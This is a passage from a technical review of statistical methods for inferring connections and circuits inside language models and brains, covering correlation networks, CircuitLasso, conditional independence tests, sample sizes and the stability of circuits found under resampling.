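In another 20 percent of cases, A's spike falls in one bin and the spikes of B and C fall in the next. B's earlier bin then doesn't contain the signal, so conditioning on B's past does not remove the link from A to C, and a mediated connection looks direct. Smoothing makes this worse by spreading each spike into earlier bins as well as later ones.

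Shorter bins preserve the order of spikes better, but there are more of them to condition on. Shorten and colleagues avoid bins by describing each neuron's history as the intervals between its spikes.

### What stimulating single neurons adds

In some experiments, researchers can make a chosen neuron fire, for example by shining light on a neuron that carries a light-sensitive protein. If they trigger A at random times, a hidden common cause of A and C can no longer explain why C fires afterwards, provided that the light does not also activate other neurons.

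But stimulating A measures only its total effect on C. To isolate the direct effect, as path patching does, an experimenter would have to hold every neuron between A and C at its usual activity.

Timing can help if the recording is fast enough. If the direct route takes 2 milliseconds and the route through B takes 4, a response in C after 2 milliseconds is good evidence of a direct link. A later response could come from either route, because some direct connections are slow.

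## Inferring connections in language models from activations alone

Unlike most neuroscientists, researchers who study language models can intervene, but recording activations takes less compute. One ordinary run per prompt gives every activation in the model, without a counterfactual prompt or a gradient. Several groups have therefore applied statistical methods used on brain recordings to language models. Some of the resulting networks of inferred connections predict a model's behaviour very well, but they are much less reliable as maps of direct connections, partly because a language model computes without noise, which weakens conditional measures such as partial correlation.

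### Networks of correlated neurons

The simplest network links neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built such networks for one layer at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their "neurons" are the entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, which has 768 entries in Pythia-160M. They ran the models on passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens and calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of neurons across the tokens of each passage.

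They then trained a probe, a small auxiliary predictor, to estimate the model's perplexity on a passage from these correlations. Perplexity is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. On passages the probe had not seen, the correlations explained 89 to 91 percent of the variance in perplexity in three small models, while a similar probe that used activations explained 39 to 43 percent. With only 1 percent of the correlations, the probe still explained over 60 percent. There are hundreds of times as many correlations as neurons, which may account for part of the advantage.

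Neurons with many strong correlations, called hubs, also matter to the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues set the top 1 percent of hubs in a middle layer to zero and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell by 45 to 70 percent, while zeroing randomly chosen neurons lowered it by less than 1 percent. Zeroing the most active neurons did less damage than zeroing the hubs.

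No edge in these graphs can be a direct connection. All the neurons in a graph belong to the same layer, and the model computes them in parallel, so none affects another. Their correlations must come from earlier shared causes, starting with the text. The text also determines the perplexity, so the correlations can predict perplexity without showing which neuron influences which. The hub experiment isn't evidence of direct connections either, because it removes neurons, not the links between them.

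*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) joins attention heads with undirected edges based on canonical correlations, which measure how closely two heads' output vectors vary together across questions. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) finds groups of neurons by using independent component analysis to split recorded activity into statistically independent patterns. Masking a key group, typically less than 2 percent of the neurons, can badly impair the model. However, the method identifies only which neurons form a group, not which of them influence the others.

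Comparing adjacent layers gives each link a possible direction. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links SAE features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlate across the tokens of a prompt. This can still produce a false link if two features in the earlier layer usually occur together but only one drives a feature in the later layer, because both will correlate with the later feature. The study checks its results by switching off whole groups of linked features and measuring how the model's predictions change, which again tests the groups, not the individual links.

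### Regressing each activation on all earlier ones

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that tries to account for the other components.

1. Run the model on many prompts and record the outputs of the chosen attention and MLP components. Average each activation over the tokens of the prompt.
2. Put the components in the order in which the model computes them.
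3. Predict each activation from all the activations of earlier components by linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Draw an edge wherever a coefficient between two components is not zero.

The regression chooses the coefficients A that minimise

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Here X is the matrix of recorded activations, with one row per activation and one column per prompt. The entry of A in row i and column j is the coefficient of activation i in the prediction of activation j. The first term is the squared prediction error, and ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The method fixes every coefficient from a later component to an earlier one at zero, so the model's architecture, not the data, determines the direction of each edge.

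This kind of regression is called the lasso, and its penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. In the three-variable example from the first section, B = A + noise and C = B + 0.5A + noise. An ordinary regression of C on A and B gives coefficients of 0.5 and 1. With unlimited data, mean squared error as the loss and λ = 0.2, the lasso gives 0.4 and 1, so it keeps the direct link from A to C. In the plain chain, where C = B + noise, it gives 0 and 0.95, so it correctly omits the direct link.

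Yin and colleagues aim to recover the "dependency skeleton", their term for which components influence which others. They don't claim to recover the size of each causal effect, and they describe the linear equations as a stand-in for the model's real, nonlinear computation.

Averaging over tokens discards information that can matter. In the name-completion circuit, the Induction heads act at the second "John" and the Name Movers at the last token. An average over the whole prompt mixes each head's activity at the relevant token with its activity everywhere else.

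### Scoring the method on circuits known in advance

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 small transformers with known circuits in *InterpBench* for testing methods like this one. They trained 85 of them to carry out the same steps as programs compiled with Tracr, which itself produces transformers with unrealistically sparse weights. The last one implements a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

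The researchers train the transformer to meet three requirements. It must give the right answers. When they patch a component in the circuit with its activation from another input, the output must change just as it does when they make the same swap in the program. When they patch a component outside the circuit, the output must not change. Without this last requirement, components outside the circuit can do part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both patching tests on every validation example.

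Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG, the gradient methods for scoring edges, on these 16 models and the name-completion model. They measured accuracy by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one would have to add or delete to turn the inferred circuit into the true one. If the true circuit has three edges and a method finds two of them plus one false edge, the distance is 2.

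| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean runtime (seconds) | False edges per case, 16 main models | Missed edges per case, 16 main models | Share of errors that are missed edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% |

CircuitLasso took a third as long as EAP-IG and was nearly as accurate. Its mean distance was the same as EAP-IG's on 12 of the 16 main models and larger on the other four. A nonlinear version lowered the mean distance over all 17 tasks to 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

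These distances look small mainly because the circuits are small. The 16 main models have 53 true edges in total, or 3.3 each, so a method that reported no edges would have a mean distance of 3.3. By the published per-case results, the mean distance was about 2.3 for CircuitLasso, 2.2 for EAP-IG and 3.1 for EAP. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the true edges and found none in four of the 16 models. Yin and colleagues argue that false edges usually do more harm than missed ones, which favours their method. But when CircuitLasso reports no edge between two components, that is weak evidence that they are not connected.

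The name-completion model is a harder test, and its results can be inferred from the overall averages and the per-case results for the other 16 models. If the averages weight all 17 tasks equally, the distance on this model was about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG and about 12 for EAP. EAP, the weakest method overall, was therefore the best on the largest circuit, so the ranking may not hold for bigger models.

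The benchmark's definition of a true edge also may not suit a regression. InterpBench training compares only outputs, so one component may still influence another in a way the program does not specify, as long as the output stays the same. A regression could detect that influence, and the benchmark would count it as a false edge. EAP estimates effects on the output, so it should correctly leave out that edge. Compiled programs also rarely contain the interactions between routes that are common in GPT-2.

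### A link between "himself" and "hungry"

CircuitLasso is attractive mainly because it can handle SAE features, which are too numerous for testing one edge at a time. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features per layer, on 8,551 sentences from a collection that linguists use to study grammaticality. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence and regressed the features of each layer on those of the layer before. Because there are more features than sentences, many sets of coefficients could fit the data perfectly, so the penalty strongly influences which links appear.

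Some of the links are plausible. For example, a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self" connects to similar features in the previous layers. But it also has a link from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and say it arises because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

One of their example sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", shows how this could happen. The "-self" feature is active only at "himself". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect the feature at "himself". Averaging over the sentence hides the order of the words, so a feature that responds to "himself" and one that responds to "hungry" appear to be active together.

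Yin and colleagues also say that a link from a feature about eating to a feature about hunger runs in the wrong causal direction, because people get hungry before they eat. This confuses causes in the world with causes inside the model, where a mention of food can still lead to a representation of hunger. Only an experiment on the model can show whether the eating feature drives the hunger feature.

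Their tests of individual edges don't settle such questions either, because they set an edge's coefficient to zero and measure the effect on the output of the linear stand-in, not of GPT-2. They do test whole features in GPT-2 itself, by switching them off. Their circuits performed about as well on this test as circuits from an intervention-based method, which is good evidence that they contain features that matter.

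### Leaving out the layers in between

The version for components predicts each activation from all earlier components together, but the version for features uses only one earlier layer at a time. Yin and colleagues say one can repeat this for every pair of earlier and later layers. When the two layers aren't adjacent, the published equation has no term for the layers between them, so it can't separate direct from mediated dependence.

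In the three-variable example, suppose that A, B and C are in layers 1, 2 and 3. Regressing C on A alone gives the total effect, 1.5. Without the direct link, the coefficient would be 1, and the method would still draw an edge from A to C.

In the study of GPT-2 small, the features describe the residual stream after each layer. Everything that reaches layer 3 from layer 1 passes through the stream after layer 2, so if the features at all three layers count as components, any link from layer 1 to layer 3 is mediated. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem in the circuits they interpret by using only adjacent layers. Even then, the regression omits whatever part of the signal the autoencoder fails to capture, and it can wrongly attribute the effects of that part to a feature.

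### Why conditioning needs noise

A language model's activations are fixed functions of the prompt, so running the same prompt again gives the same numbers, whereas a brain neuron's response varies each time an animal sees the same image. A researcher who conditions on the prompt therefore has no variation left and cannot find a connection with any measure of dependence. All the variation has to come from differences between prompts.

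In a language model, the noise in B in the three-variable example would correspond to other components, which also depend on the prompt. If B receives little from other components, it is almost a copy of A, and A hardly varies once B is known. The table shows what happens as the noise in B shrinks while the noise in C stays at a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of B's noise | Share of A's variance that B does not explain | Correlation of A and C | Partial correlation given B | Direct effect of A on C |
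|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.83 | Undefined | 0.5 |

The partial correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.05 although the direct link does not change. An intervention that holds B fixed still detects the link in every row.

The lasso has the same problem. When B's noise has a standard deviation of 1, leaving out A raises the quantity that the lasso minimises from 1.29 to 1.37. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the increase is less than 0.002, so chance variation in the data can determine whether the edge appears. With no noise, A and B are identical. Coefficients on A and B of 0.4 and 1, 0 and 1.4, or 1.4 and 0 then fit equally well and carry the same penalty, so the regression doesn't show whether A, B or both affect C.

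Methods that delete edges after finding conditional independence can fail even in a plain chain. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain from X through Y to Z in which Y is a fixed function of X. Once X is known, Y cannot vary, so Y and Z are independent given X. The PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, therefore deletes the true edge from Y to Z. It also correctly deletes the edge from X to Z, because Y separates the two, and so leaves Z without any cause. In a language model, X could be the prompt, Y an early head, and Z a later head that takes the early head's output as input.

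Researchers in causal discovery have tried to adapt their methods to such cases. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes an approach that first removes every variable that others fully determine. In a language model, this would remove all the components and leave only the prompt. Other approaches detect these variables and adjust the tests, but they can still only narrow the answer to a set of graphs that explain the data equally well.

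Recording every component means no common cause is hidden, but the other recorded components can together explain all the variation in a sender. Conditioning on fewer components leaves more of that variation unexplained, but mediated links and common causes can then be mistaken for direct connections.

CircuitLasso doesn't fail completely, because it fits linear regressions to a nonlinear model. An MLP layer's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear prediction leaves an error. This error provides some of the variation that noise provides in a brain. Yin and colleagues therefore call the residual linearisation error instead of noise, and they do not rely on theorems that guarantee the right graph.

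But the same curvature can create false links, as in the earlier example of two neurons that share a nonlinear response to a common cause. CircuitLasso needs the model to be nonlinear enough to tell components apart, but close enough to linear for the coefficients to be meaningful. A nonlinear regression would not solve this problem, because the better it predicts a sender from earlier components, the less of the sender's variation it leaves unexplained.

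### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same neurons by correlation and by intervention. They gave five models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They identified a few attention heads in each model that mattered for this task, then ranked the individual entries of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons.

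For the causal ranking, they set one neuron to zero at every token and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer. For the correlational ranking, which requires no intervention, they sorted prompts into eight groups by the neuron's activation at the last token. They then calculated the information gain, which is how much knowing a prompt's group reduced uncertainty about whether it asked for network information or was an ordinary question.

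| Model | Heads considered | Top neuron in the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one model. They agreed on the head in three others, but Qwen3-8B had only one head to choose from. The rankings can differ because several neurons may carry the same information. Each then predicts the kind of prompt, but removing any one has little effect. A neuron can also be necessary for copying an IP address without being the best indicator that the prompt contains a question about one.

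Agreement between the rankings did not make the correlation reliable on other data either. In Qwen3.5-4B, the neuron that came first in both rankings separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on held-out examples from the original dataset, but did barely better than chance on internet records from another source and on unrelated trivia questions. A detector that used the full outputs of all nine heads still separated the two kinds perfectly on both.

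## How many samples a test of conditional dependence needs

A partial correlation calculated from a finite set of prompts is almost never exactly zero, even when two components have no direct link, so researchers need a test to decide whether a value is too large to be due to chance. A hundred samples can be enough for a few variables, but testing all the heads of even a small language model takes a thousand or more independent prompts. Every test also depends on assumptions about the data.

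### Fisher's test for one link

The usual test for a partial correlation is Fisher's. Let r be the partial correlation in the sample, n the number of samples and k the number of conditioning variables. The test computes

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

score = z √(n − k − 3)

The transformed value z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − k − 3). If the true partial correlation is zero and the data are Gaussian, the score, z divided by this error, falls outside ±1.96 5 percent of the time. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe this test as the fastest in common use and the default in most software that infers causal graphs from continuous data.

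In the three-variable example with a direct link from A to C, the true partial correlation given B is 1/3, so z is 0.35. With one conditioning variable, the score is typically about 1.8 for 30 samples and 3.4 for 100. Scores vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 1, so the test detects this link 42 percent of the time with 30 samples and 92 percent with 100. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 70 samples.

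### Testing 9,504 pairs of heads

Suppose a researcher records one number per head in GPT-2 small and tests all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If no links exist, testing each pair at the 5 percent level will still produce about 475 false links. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false link at 5 percent or less. A pair's z-score must then exceed 4.55 in absolute value, instead of 1.96, to count as a link.

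The layers before the last contain 132 heads, so testing one of them as the sender to a last-layer head means conditioning on the other 131. Each conditioning variable reduces the effective sample size by one. The table gives the smallest sample partial correlation that passes the corrected test. When the true partial correlation equals this threshold, the sample value passes about half the time, so the last column gives the true value needed to pass 80 percent of the time.

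| Independent prompts | Smallest that passes, receiver in layer 1 (k = 11) | Smallest that passes, receiver in last layer (k = 131) | Detected 80% of the time, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The test would detect a last-layer link with a partial correlation of 1/3 only 4 percent of the time with 200 prompts, but almost always with 1,000.

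Some methods avoid this loss by conditioning on only a few variables at a time. The PC algorithm tries small conditioning sets before larger ones, but it deletes an edge as soon as one test fails to find dependence. If it runs ten independent tests on a real edge, each with a 90 percent chance of detecting the dependence, it keeps the edge only about 35 percent of the time.

### Tokens are not independent samples, and heads are not single numbers

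A researcher could get 100,000 samples by recording 1,000 tokens from each of 100 texts. But tokens from one text share a topic and a style, and attention makes the activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. The partial correlation is essentially an average of products of two prediction errors, one product per token. If the products for two tokens in the same text have a correlation of ρ, and each text supplies m tokens, then N tokens are worth

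N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.05, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 1,960. A test that counts them all as independent inflates every score about sevenfold, and more than half of the absent links would pass even the Bonferroni threshold. Prompts built from one template can have the same problem. One remedy is to resample whole texts instead of tokens when estimating the standard error, much as researchers resample prompts to check whether a patched circuit is stable.

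Recording one number per head also discards most of the head's output, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. If a head writes a vector on some prompts and its negative on others, the vector's length stays the same, so a test that uses the length misses the signal. Reducing a mediator to one number also makes influence that passes through its other 63 dimensions look direct.

Using all the dimensions turns the 131 other heads into 8,384 conditioning variables, so Fisher's test needs at least 8,388 prompts to be calculated at all. Each pair of heads also has 4,096 pairs of numbers to test, which makes about 39 million tests in total. After Bonferroni correction, detecting a sample partial correlation of 0.15 would take about 10,000 independent prompts instead of 1,000.

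### What a sparsity penalty buys

Fisher's test fails when there are more candidate senders than samples. The lasso, which CircuitLasso uses, can still work if only a few of the candidates matter. Its penalty has to be large enough to suppress the strongest chance correlation, which grows slowly with the number of candidates. The Bonferroni threshold grows slowly for the same reason, from 4.55 for 9,504 tests to 5.45 for a million.

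Even with unlimited data, the lasso selects the right edges only under certain conditions. One is that every real edge must be strong enough that the penalty doesn't shrink it to zero. In the three-variable example with a penalty of λ = 0.2, the lasso removes any positive direct effect of A on C that is 0.1 or smaller.

The senders that do not affect the receiver must also not resemble the real senders too closely. To check this, one uses linear regression to predict each sender that has no effect from the real senders, then adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of the coefficient for any real sender that lowers the receiver's activation. Each total must lie between −1 and 1.

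Suppose that C = B₁ + B₂ + noise, where B₁ and B₂ are independent heads with variance 1. Another head, D, reads both of them but has no effect on C:

D = ⅔B₁ + ⅔B₂ + noise of variance 1/9

The coefficients add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. With λ = 0.2 and unlimited data, the lasso gives B₁ and B₂ coefficients of 0.7 and D a false coefficient of 0.3. It uses D because a single penalized coefficient on D captures both signals. A smaller penalty shrinks D's coefficient in proportion but never removes it, whereas ordinary regression would correctly give D zero. This is a serious concern in a transformer, where many heads read the same earlier heads.

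When senders are nearly collinear, meaning almost copies of each other, the lasso can select an irrelevant one even if the condition holds. Suppose that only B affects C, with noise of variance 1, and that an irrelevant head D has a correlation of 0.99 with B. The total is then 0.99, just inside the limit. With λ = 0.2, the lasso still includes D about 40 percent of the time with 1,000 samples and about 16 percent of the time with 20,000.

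### Why no test works for all continuous data

Fisher's test can also fail when the data are not Gaussian. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which A is B times one noise term and C is B times another. A and C are independent given B, but both tend to be large when B is large, which makes their partial correlation vary more between samples than Fisher's test assumes. If B and the noise terms are standard Gaussian, a nominal 5 percent test reports a link about 26 percent of the time in large samples. If all 9,504 pairs of heads behaved this way, about 80 false links would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

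Shah and Peters proved that, for continuous variables, no useful test of conditional dependence can limit false positives for every possible distribution of the data. If a test reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time in every case where A and C are independent given B, then it also reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time in every case where they are dependent given B, whatever the sample size. A test that ignored the data and reported dependence at random 5 percent of the time would do as well.

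The proof hides A in the distant decimal places of B. Suppose that A is 0.37 and B is 0.52 on some prompt. Changing B to 0.5200000037 barely alters the data, but B now contains A. After this change on every prompt, A cannot vary once B is known, so A and C are conditionally independent given B. A test that detects a link in the original data will almost always report one in the altered data too, where it is false. A test that keeps false positives at 5 percent on the altered data can therefore detect the real link in the original data only about 5 percent of the time.

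*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a common cause whose thirtieth decimal digit drives two variables. Anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will conclude that the variables are directly related.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) considers a weaker requirement. The false-positive rate must eventually fall to 5 percent for each distribution as data accumulate, but no single sample size has to be large enough for all distributions. Under this requirement, some tests have at least a little power against every kind of dependence, and with enough data they detect any dependence above a chosen strength with near certainty. But every test still has almost no power against some kinds of dependence. The guarantee is also hard to use, because a researcher with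 1,000 prompts can't know whether 1,000 is enough.

### Assumptions that restore power

Real activations probably do not encode one another in their thirtieth digits, and a researcher willing to assume this can test for conditional dependence. The simplest case is when B takes only a few values, such as which of two names comes first. The researcher can then test, for each value of B, whether A and C are related.

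Knowing how A is distributed for each value of B also helps. Recordings do not provide this distribution, but an experimenter who holds B fixed and overwrites A with random values knows it because they chose it.

Otherwise, the researcher has to assume that A and C depend on B in a way that a regression can learn. Shah and Peters propose a test based on this assumption, the generalised covariance measure:

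1. Predict A from B and C from B with any suitable regression method.
2. For each sample, multiply the error in A by the error in C.
3. Average these products, multiply by √n, and divide by the products' standard deviation.

If A and C are independent given B, the result behaves like Fisher's score. Dividing by the products' own standard deviation avoids the false positives in the multiplication example. The main requirement is that the mean squared errors in the two estimated regression functions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n. The lasso can meet this requirement when B consists of many variables and only a few matter. Here the lasso only has to predict well, which is easier than choosing the right edges.

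If the regression is wrong, more data can make a false positive more likely. In the earlier example where a common cause drives two neurons through the same slightly curved function, linear regression leaves a false partial correlation of 0.15. With 100 samples, Fisher's score is typically about 1.5, which is not significant. With 1,000 samples, it is about 4.9, which passes the Bonferroni threshold for all the heads in GPT-2 small.

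He and colleagues argue that such regression errors, more than hidden digits, explain the false positives seen in practice. They studied kernel tests, which compare samples with similar values of B and can therefore detect links that the generalised covariance measure misses. For example, A may raise C for some values of B and lower it for others, so the average product is zero. A kernel test needs a setting for how close two values of B must be to count as similar. The setting that gives the test the most power can also make it report regression errors as links. In one simulated case, a test missed no links but had a false-positive rate of 21 percent. In another, it missed 8 percent of links and had a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

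### How practical tests perform

In *Efficient Ensemble Conditional Independence Test Framework for Causal Discovery*, Guan and Kuang (2025) compared several tests on 1,200 simulated samples with nonlinear relationships. The noise had heavy tails, so extreme values were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The researchers set each test to a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

| Test | False positives, heavy tails | Links detected, heavy tails | False positives, heavier tails | Links detected, heavier tails |
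|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's | 22% | 70% | 9% | 51% |
| RCIT (fast kernel test) | 4% | 85% | 4% | 55% |
| CMIknn (nearest neighbours) | 12% | 99% | 12% | 98% |
| CCIT (trained classifier) | 45% | 90% | 45% | 90% |

Only RCIT kept false positives below 5 percent, and it missed almost half of the links when the tails were heavier. Fisher's test had fewer false positives with the heavier tails, so the tails alone can't explain its errors. The nonlinear relationships are a likelier cause. Guan and Kuang also split the data into subsets of 400 samples, tested each and combined the results, but this lowered CCIT's false-positive rate only to between 29 and 35 percent.

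Recent work has reduced these errors but not eliminated them. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) recalibrates a test's false-positive rate. With 200 samples and ten conditioning variables, this brought the rate closer to its target but reduced the test's power somewhat. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) finds that a sequential kernel test can limit excess false positives if its regressions are accurate enough.

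Tests that can detect many forms of dependence also need more data. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (Nguyen, Duong and Nguyen, 2026) uses a neural network to check whether A changes any part of C's distribution once B is known. On simulated links designed to be hard to find, with five conditioning variables, the test detected 61 percent with 250 samples, 89 percent with 1,000 and 98 percent with 1,500. Testing whether an earlier head directly affects a last-layer head in GPT-2 small would mean conditioning on the other 131 earlier heads, or 131 variables even with one number per head, so the test would probably detect fewer links in language models at these sample sizes.

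### Links not detected and links shown to be absent

A test that finds no dependence has not shown that the link is absent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a weak result may mean that the variables are independent, that the test has too little power, that opposite effects cancel, or that the dependence appears only at extreme values. Averin and colleagues add that if an algorithm wrongly deletes an edge for one of these reasons, it may also draw other edges in the wrong direction. A stricter threshold prevents false edges but causes more of these wrong deletions.

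To argue that a link is absent, a researcher has to choose a size below which a link is negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger. With 30 samples and one conditioning variable, a sample partial correlation of exactly zero has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.37. The true value could therefore be 1/3, as in the three-variable example. With 1,000 independent prompts, the interval for a last-layer head is ±0.07 for one pair of heads chosen in advance, or ±0.15 if it must hold for all 9,504 pairs at once.

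These intervals rule out only linear dependence, and they do not limit the size of the direct effect. In the earlier example where B is almost a copy of A, the partial correlation is 0.05 but the direct effect is 0.5. With 1,000 samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the direct effect would typically run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data would be consistent with both no effect and an effect twice the true size.

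A graph inferred from recordings should distinguish pairs with a detected link, pairs where any link must be smaller than a stated size, and undecided pairs. With 200 prompts, most pairs of heads whose later head is in GPT-2 small's last layer would probably be undecided.

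## Finding the same circuit again with other prompts and settings

A circuit usually describes a whole task, so researchers average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges that pass a cut-off. The resulting circuit depends on which prompts they used, even though an intervention on any one pair gives the same result every time. Repeating the search with other prompts or settings has often produced quite different edges. Researchers disagree about whether different edges mean different computations.

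### Two edges near the cut-off

Suppose a researcher scores two edges on four prompts and has room in the circuit for only one of them.

| Prompt | Score of edge X | Score of edge Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.475 |

Edge X has the higher mean and goes into the circuit. The researcher can check how much this depends on the sample by using the bootstrap, which means drawing four prompts at random from the original four, with repeats allowed, and averaging again. If the draw is prompts 1, 3, 3 and 4, the means are 0.30 for X and 0.49 for Y, so Y replaces X. This happens whenever at most one of the four draws is prompt 1 or 2, which has a probability of 5/16, or 31 percent. With 100 prompts, half like prompts 1 and 2 and half like prompts 3 and 4, the probability is still 31 percent, but with 1,000 it is 3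 percent.

A similar calculation shows how many prompts a whole circuit needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a component's score across prompts, and suppose the researcher keeps every component whose mean score exceeds a fixed cut-off. If every true mean lies at least δ from the cut-off, the chance of even one mistake is at most about 5 percent when the number of prompts n satisfies

n ≥ (zσ/δ)²

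With a Bonferroni correction, z is 3.39 for choosing among GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 4.67 for choosing among its 32,491 edges. If δ is a tenth of σ, the researcher needs about 1,150 prompts for the heads and 2,180 for the edges. Halving δ quadruples both numbers, so the distance from the cut-off matters far more than the number of candidates. The guarantee is hard to use because the researcher doesn't know δ, and some of the 32,491 edges will almost certainly lie very close to any cut-off.

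### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much real circuits change. They used three tasks (name completion, subject-verb agreement and greater-than) and three models (GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version).

In GPT-2 small, on name completion and greater-than, the exact patching score of a single edge often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates of these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average over many prompts can still be reliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, for example, the standard error over 1,000 prompts is only about 3 percent of the mean. But with noisier scores, more edges could fall on either side of the cut-off depending on which prompts are used.

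Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the entire search on each, mostly with EAP-IG. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same sentence generators. They compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The table shows the mean index over pairs of circuits.

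| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Name completion | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Name completion | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
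| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The averages are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Across the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its bootstrap index is above 0.8. Only the circuit in the last row meets this threshold, and it has a single edge.

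They take the higher figures for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. This comparison is doubtful, because a new dataset should vary about as much as a bootstrap dataset of the same size. Circuit quality also differed greatly between the two experiments. For name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit and the full model gave different answers on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15 percent with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the size or content of the datasets.

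Changing the method could replace nearly the whole circuit. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found 35 edges between them and shared 3. One version averaged the edge scores over prompts and the other took their median, and the two also used different replacement values. For name completion, the circuit from a method that averages the gradient at only the two original prompts shared 1 edge out of 14 with the most typical circuit. Agreement circuits were more alike, with similarity indices between 0.53 and 0.96.

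These circuits may be too small for us to learn much about the model from them. Five of the greater-than circuits, with 10 to 23 edges, each gave a different answer from the full model on 20 percent of prompts, and their KL divergences from it were the same to two digits. We would expect this if the chosen edges hardly affected the output.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the counterfactual prompt with the original prompt plus random noise in its embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit found with weak noise may therefore not match one found with strong noise.

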